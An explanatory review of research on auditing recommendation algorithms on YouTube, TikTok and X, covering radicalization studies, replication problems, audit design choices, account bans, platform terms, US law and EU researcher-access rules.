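Observing real people shows which recommendations they accept and how else they reach videos. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that tracked their browsing between July and December 2020. The extension also recorded the recommendations beside each YouTube video and whether the viewer subscribed to the channel.

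The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as David Duke's, and "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's. They say alternative channels present discredited views as marginalized ones. Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views. For alternative channels, the figure was 92.9%.

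About half the views of both kinds came directly after a page outside YouTube, compared with about 41% of views of mainstream news channels. The difference is modest, so it is not strong evidence against the recommender's influence.

Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
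| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row represents a tiny share of viewing but a larger share of people. If the 3% figure held for the 250 million Americans who use YouTube, it would amount to 7.5 million people in about five months. The definition is also strict, because it excludes every later visit by someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation and then subscribed.

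In their data, 54.3% of the recommendations shown beside videos from extremist channels led to alternative or extremist channels, but of the recommendations that people followed, 73.8% did. This supports the view that choice matters, because viewers picked the more extreme options from what YouTube offered. As in the invented example above, the same pattern would make a randomly clicking bot look moderate beside a person who had found much of the same material through recommendations.

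Viewers' prior attitudes strongly predicted how long they watched alternative channels. Chen and colleagues had measures of hostile sexism from 2018, two years before they recorded any viewing. Their model predicted 0.4 minutes a week on these channels for people with the lowest score and 383 minutes for those with the highest. The researchers do not call this relationship causal, because YouTube's recommendations could have helped form those attitudes before 2018.

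### What people come to believe

The Annenberg School for Communication published a news page about the counterfactual bots under the headline *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*. That headline goes beyond what the bots could test, since a bot has no opinions to change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage.

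Three of their experiments recruited 7,851 people. Each participant watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Participants answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again right after watching, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

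The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. Opinions hardly moved, with two exceptions, both in the third experiment. Slanted recommendations there made conservatives 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected a large immediate shift.

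But the groups differed only slightly in what they watched. Each person made four choices, so a gap of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of a video per person. A difference that small is unlikely to have changed many minds about gun control.

In a fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, Liu, Hu and colleagues strengthened the treatment by assigning participants a series of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. The series either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, though moderates' opinions did depend on whether they saw the liberal or the conservative series. The videos could therefore persuade people, which makes the null result for increasing extremity more convincing.

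In the first three experiments, sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the recommendations didn't adapt to a person's earlier viewing. The results can't rule out an effect that builds over years, or one confined to a small group of susceptible people. Liu, Hu and colleagues had trouble finding enough participants even for sessions of this length, and they suspect that a controlled experiment may never find an effect too small for theirs to detect.

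## Obstacles to auditing: changing feeds, blocked accounts, terms of service and law

Most of the results above come from audits that were run only once. Platforms keep changing their software and users keep posting new videos, so a result can go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how well such findings last. They repeated two earlier audits (Boeker and Urman, 2022; Vombatkere and colleagues, 2024) and used a similarity measure from a third.

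### Repeating a TikTok audit

The earlier audits examined which signals TikTok uses to personalize its feed. Mosnar and colleagues ran accounts in pairs in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's study. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions held about a day apart. One account in each pair was the control, and the other differed from it in one respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators.

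Getting this to run took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long a puppet should watch a video. Boeker and Urman had also given some puppets an interest in a sports event that had long since ended. On TikTok, about one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, far more than in the earlier audits. The page's underlying structure also changed several times while the team was working.

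In the new audit, location still had a strong effect, and about 36% of recommended videos matched the interests assigned to an account, within the 30% to 50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported. But among user actions, watching a video now mattered most. The earlier audits had found that following a creator mattered most and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it.

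The evidence that TikTok had changed its algorithm is weak. After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts that people used only through TikTok's website. If TikTok never recorded the follows, the audit couldn't measure their effect.

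The ranking of user actions by their effect on personalization also depends on the measure. One sign of personalization is that a feed moves from popular videos toward less popular ones. For accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, the average view count fell by 67% between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 18% for their controls. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. By this measure, likes and follows had an effect but longer watching did not, which is closer to the old result. Watching ranked first only when the team compared the videos' hashtags, and those differences were about one or two percentage points.

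Mosnar and colleagues had also updated the list of interests and corrected what they considered a flaw in the earlier work, where some puppets watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. So they can't separate the effects of changes in TikTok from those of changes in method. When they repeated some of their tests soon afterwards, they reached the same conclusions, which suggests the method is stable over a few weeks. Comparing results across years would require the original code and a record of every video the original puppets saw.

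### Design choices that change the answer

Nobody outside the company that runs a real platform knows what an audit should find, so it is hard to tell which audit design is most accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, avoided this problem by simulating Twitter. They trained a model on tweets seen by volunteers to predict which ones a person would like or retweet. They then generated two feeds for each of 6,363 French accounts over 15 days, one with the highest predicted engagement first and the other with the newest tweets first.

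Auditors of Twitter had typically used a handful of puppets that followed a few dozen accounts each, whereas three-quarters of real users follow more than 150. In the simulation, this affected the results a great deal. For users following between 10 and 100 accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the engagement feed, a gap of two hours. With a realistic spread of follows, the ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, so the gap nearly doubled. (In one passage Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that following few accounts may exaggerate the difference between feeds, but their figures and their discussion point the other way.)

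Short sessions exaggerate the difference in author variety between the engagement and chronological feeds. If an auditor recorded only the top 10 tweets, the engagement feed's variety would look 40% lower than the chronological feed's. With realistic session lengths, it was about 30% lower.

The most important choice was how to group the users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the amplification of a group of politicians as

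$$a = \frac{\text{times their tweets appear in the engagement feed}}{\text{times their tweets appear in the chronological feed}} - 1$$

Across all users, far-right members of the French parliament appeared about 70% more often in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed. The figures for left-wing members were lower, so an auditor would report a right-wing bias. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split the users by their politics, each group mostly saw more of its own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from President Macron's centrist party. The ranking rule contained no political information beyond what the model had learned about likes and retweets.

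The simulation had no feedback between sessions and doesn't reproduce Twitter's real system, but it shows that an overall political tilt can appear when a system just gives people more of what they already favor. That is a reason to be cautious about any audit that reports a single figure for a platform's politics.

Similar choices affect audits of YouTube. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, trained puppets on 32 videos, then had each puppet open one seed video and follow recommendations for ten steps. Replacing an obscure seed with a popular one changed the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 million or 2.9 million beyond normal variation, depending on the training set. Replacing all 32 training videos changed the average by 0.8 million or 1.8 million.

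The recommended videos also became less popular along the trail, falling from an average of 13.7 million views at the first step to 6 million at the tenth. Earlier auditors had disagreed about whether YouTube favors mainstream or niche videos. Auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same system on the same day, depending on whether they stop after one click or keep going.

### Blocked and missing accounts

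Chandio and colleagues explain that auditors who try to automate account creation face picture puzzles, blocking and demands for a working phone number. Getting past these barriers is expensive, so many YouTube auditors use logged-out puppets instead of the logged-in ones they would prefer.

Chandio and colleagues tested whether using logged-out puppets distorts the results. They found no significant difference between logged-in and logged-out puppets in the popularity, topics or variety of channels recommended. This is reassuring for audits of new users, but the study collected only four sets of recommendations for each type of puppet, used brand-new accounts and didn't measure political slant. The result also doesn't help auditors on X, where users have to log in to get a personalized feed.

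Platforms can also close accounts in the middle of an audit. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts toward the end of data collection and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit. Most of the 15 accounts banned after data collection had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. If a platform detects some behaviors more readily than others, the remaining accounts are no longer a fair sample of those the researchers created.

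Even one interrupted account can make an audit's results misleading. TikTok flagged the German account as suspicious before it had finished its four sessions, and its feed resembled the American feeds more than the other foreign feeds did. Mosnar and colleagues suspect that this was because the account had been shown fewer videos. A reader who didn't know about the interruption might conclude that TikTok recommends similar videos to German and American users.

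*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes a similar problem during the 2024 US election. The researchers' Texas phones lost their connection in late July and August, so they lost weeks of data just after Joe Biden withdrew from the race. TikTok's bot detection then ended the audit six days after the vote, so the data can't show whether the Republican tilt was limited to the campaign or continued after it.

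### What the platforms forbid

YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) prohibit anyone except public search engines from accessing the site "using any automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)" without written permission. The terms also apply to people who watch videos without an account, so a logged-out puppet avoids the problem of a fake account but still breaks the rule on automation.

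X has rules against both fake accounts and scraping. X's *Authenticity* (2025) allows automated accounts that comply with its developer policy, but requires every account to be "genuine and transparent as to their source, identity, and popularity". A puppet posing as a 55-year-old conservative breaks this rule. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, quotes the scraping rule from the May 2026 terms in *X Terms of Service* (2026): "you cannot scrape the Services without X's express written permission". X changed its terms again in October, but none of the changes summarized in its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) concerns scraping.

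TikTok has separate terms for researchers who use its official data tools. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, report that these terms limit researchers to the official tools and forbid them to scrape TikTok or extract content by hand. Researchers who accept the terms therefore give up the most direct way to check the data they receive.

The companies have real reasons for such rules. Spammers and governments use fake accounts to manipulate what people see, and scrapers can collect personal data on a huge scale. Puppets can also distort the figures that creators and advertisers rely on, and YouTube forbids causing "inaccurate measurements of genuine user engagement". Haroon and colleagues played 23,735 different training videos 9.9 million times, an average of about 418 plays each. If YouTube counted those plays, they would be negligible for a television network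 but could be significant for a small channel. Mosnar and colleagues tried to limit such effects by running few accounts and undoing their likes and follows afterwards.

Researchers object less to the reasons than to the remedy, because a company whose permission is required can choose its own auditors. Some conditions are reasonable. For example, YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions* for researchers requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Other conditions give the company more influence over the findings. According to Bekavac and Mayer, some platforms ask to see drafts before publication, and some reject projects by defining relevant research narrowly. They also point out that researchers who could check a platform's data only with the platform's own tools could never discover what those tools leave out.

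### Contract and crime in the United States

Breaking a website's terms is primarily a breach of contract, and the company can close the account or sue. YouTube's users also agree, as far as the law allows, to cover the company's losses and legal costs if they break its terms. A breach is a crime only if a statute makes it one. American auditors worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law.

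Haroon and colleagues address this in a footnote. They report that lawyers for the University of California reviewed the study and pointed to legal precedent for concluding that it violated neither the Act, nor YouTube's terms, nor other applicable laws, especially given the constitutional protection of free speech. They don't name the precedents, and the conclusion is their own university's opinion, not a court ruling. The conclusion about YouTube's terms is the most surprising, because 100,000 scripted browsers look very much like access by "automated means".

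A company suing for breach of contract must show what the breach cost it, which can be difficult. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit research group, for scraping public posts. According to the Knight Institute (2024), a federal court dismissed the case because the only damages X could point to came from what the group had said about it. X then added a clause to its terms, effective 15 November 2024, that sets damages in advance at $15,000 for anyone who views more than a million posts in 24 hours while breaking the rules. ConductAtlas lists the same rate, $15,000 per million posts, in the version of the terms that took effect in October 2026.

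The clause threatens bulk scraping more than it threatens most puppet audits. The 1,120 accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran on X that same November would have crossed the threshold only if each had viewed about 900 posts in a day, or 11 a minute throughout its scheduled sessions. But an audit ten times as large could easily cross it. Under the October 2026 terms, an American researcher would also have to contest the case in Texas.

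### Researcher access in the European Union

In the European Union, Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act goes further and requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public security. Some platforms let approved researchers scrape, some send data on request, and many offer a research interface.

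Mosnar and colleagues write that the provision permits researchers to break a platform's terms if their work concerns systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer are more cautious. They acknowledge that their own puppets conflict with platform terms, note that the European Commission is still debating whether scraping is a legitimate form of access, and propose that the law explicitly permit it.

A company's duty to provide data doesn't obviously give a researcher the right to pose as a user. Even explicit permission to scrape might cover only part of what a puppet does. The posts in a TikTok feed are public, but only the account itself can see which posts TikTok selected for it and in what order.

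The Commission has begun to enforce the duty. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers inadequate access. Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission has also preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of Article 40(12), because their procedures were burdensome and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

### Official data compared with a puppet's feed

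Bekavac and Mayer measured how incomplete the official data are. They ran one puppet on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok around the German election of February 2025. The puppets collected more than 4,000 posts over more than 200 hours. The researchers then searched for the same posts in Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces and reported retrieving about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts.

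The Instagram figure is already out of date. It reflects an old rule under which Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the cutoff twice:

| Minimum followers | In force from | Share of the puppet's feed excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

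The gap on TikTok has a different cause, and a new cutoff wouldn't fix it. By 4 March 2025, about a week after the puppet's last session, only 76.7% of its posts were still online. Almost the same share was available through the interface, so most of the missing posts had probably disappeared from TikTok altogether. At least roughly a third of the posts that disappeared had more than 100,000 plays.

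Only 53.6% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79.2% of the rest. Political posts made up less than a tenth of the feed, so their figure comes from a small sample. But if the pattern is general, a researcher who uses the official interface to study an election afterwards will miss many of the posts that mattered most, including those that TikTok removed for breaking its rules. A puppet avoids this problem by recording each post as it appears.

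The interfaces also leave out much of the information attached to a post. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 data fields to the browser but gave researchers only 100. This count is a crude measure because many fields are probably useless for research, but the names of some missing fields suggest that they record moderation decisions, limits on sharing or the detection of AI-generated images. Bekavac and Mayer had to rely on the names because Meta doesn't document the fields.

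Even if the companies fixed all of these problems, researchers would still need puppets or real users' data. Mosnar and colleagues note that a research interface can be used to study what is on a platform but not how the algorithm behaves. For example, it can return every video about a candidate without revealing which accounts TikTok showed them to.

Official access could make audits harder to repeat. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data from the interface at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available. A team that complies can't keep a full record of the videos it studied. Mosnar and colleagues needed such records from the earlier audits and couldn't get them.
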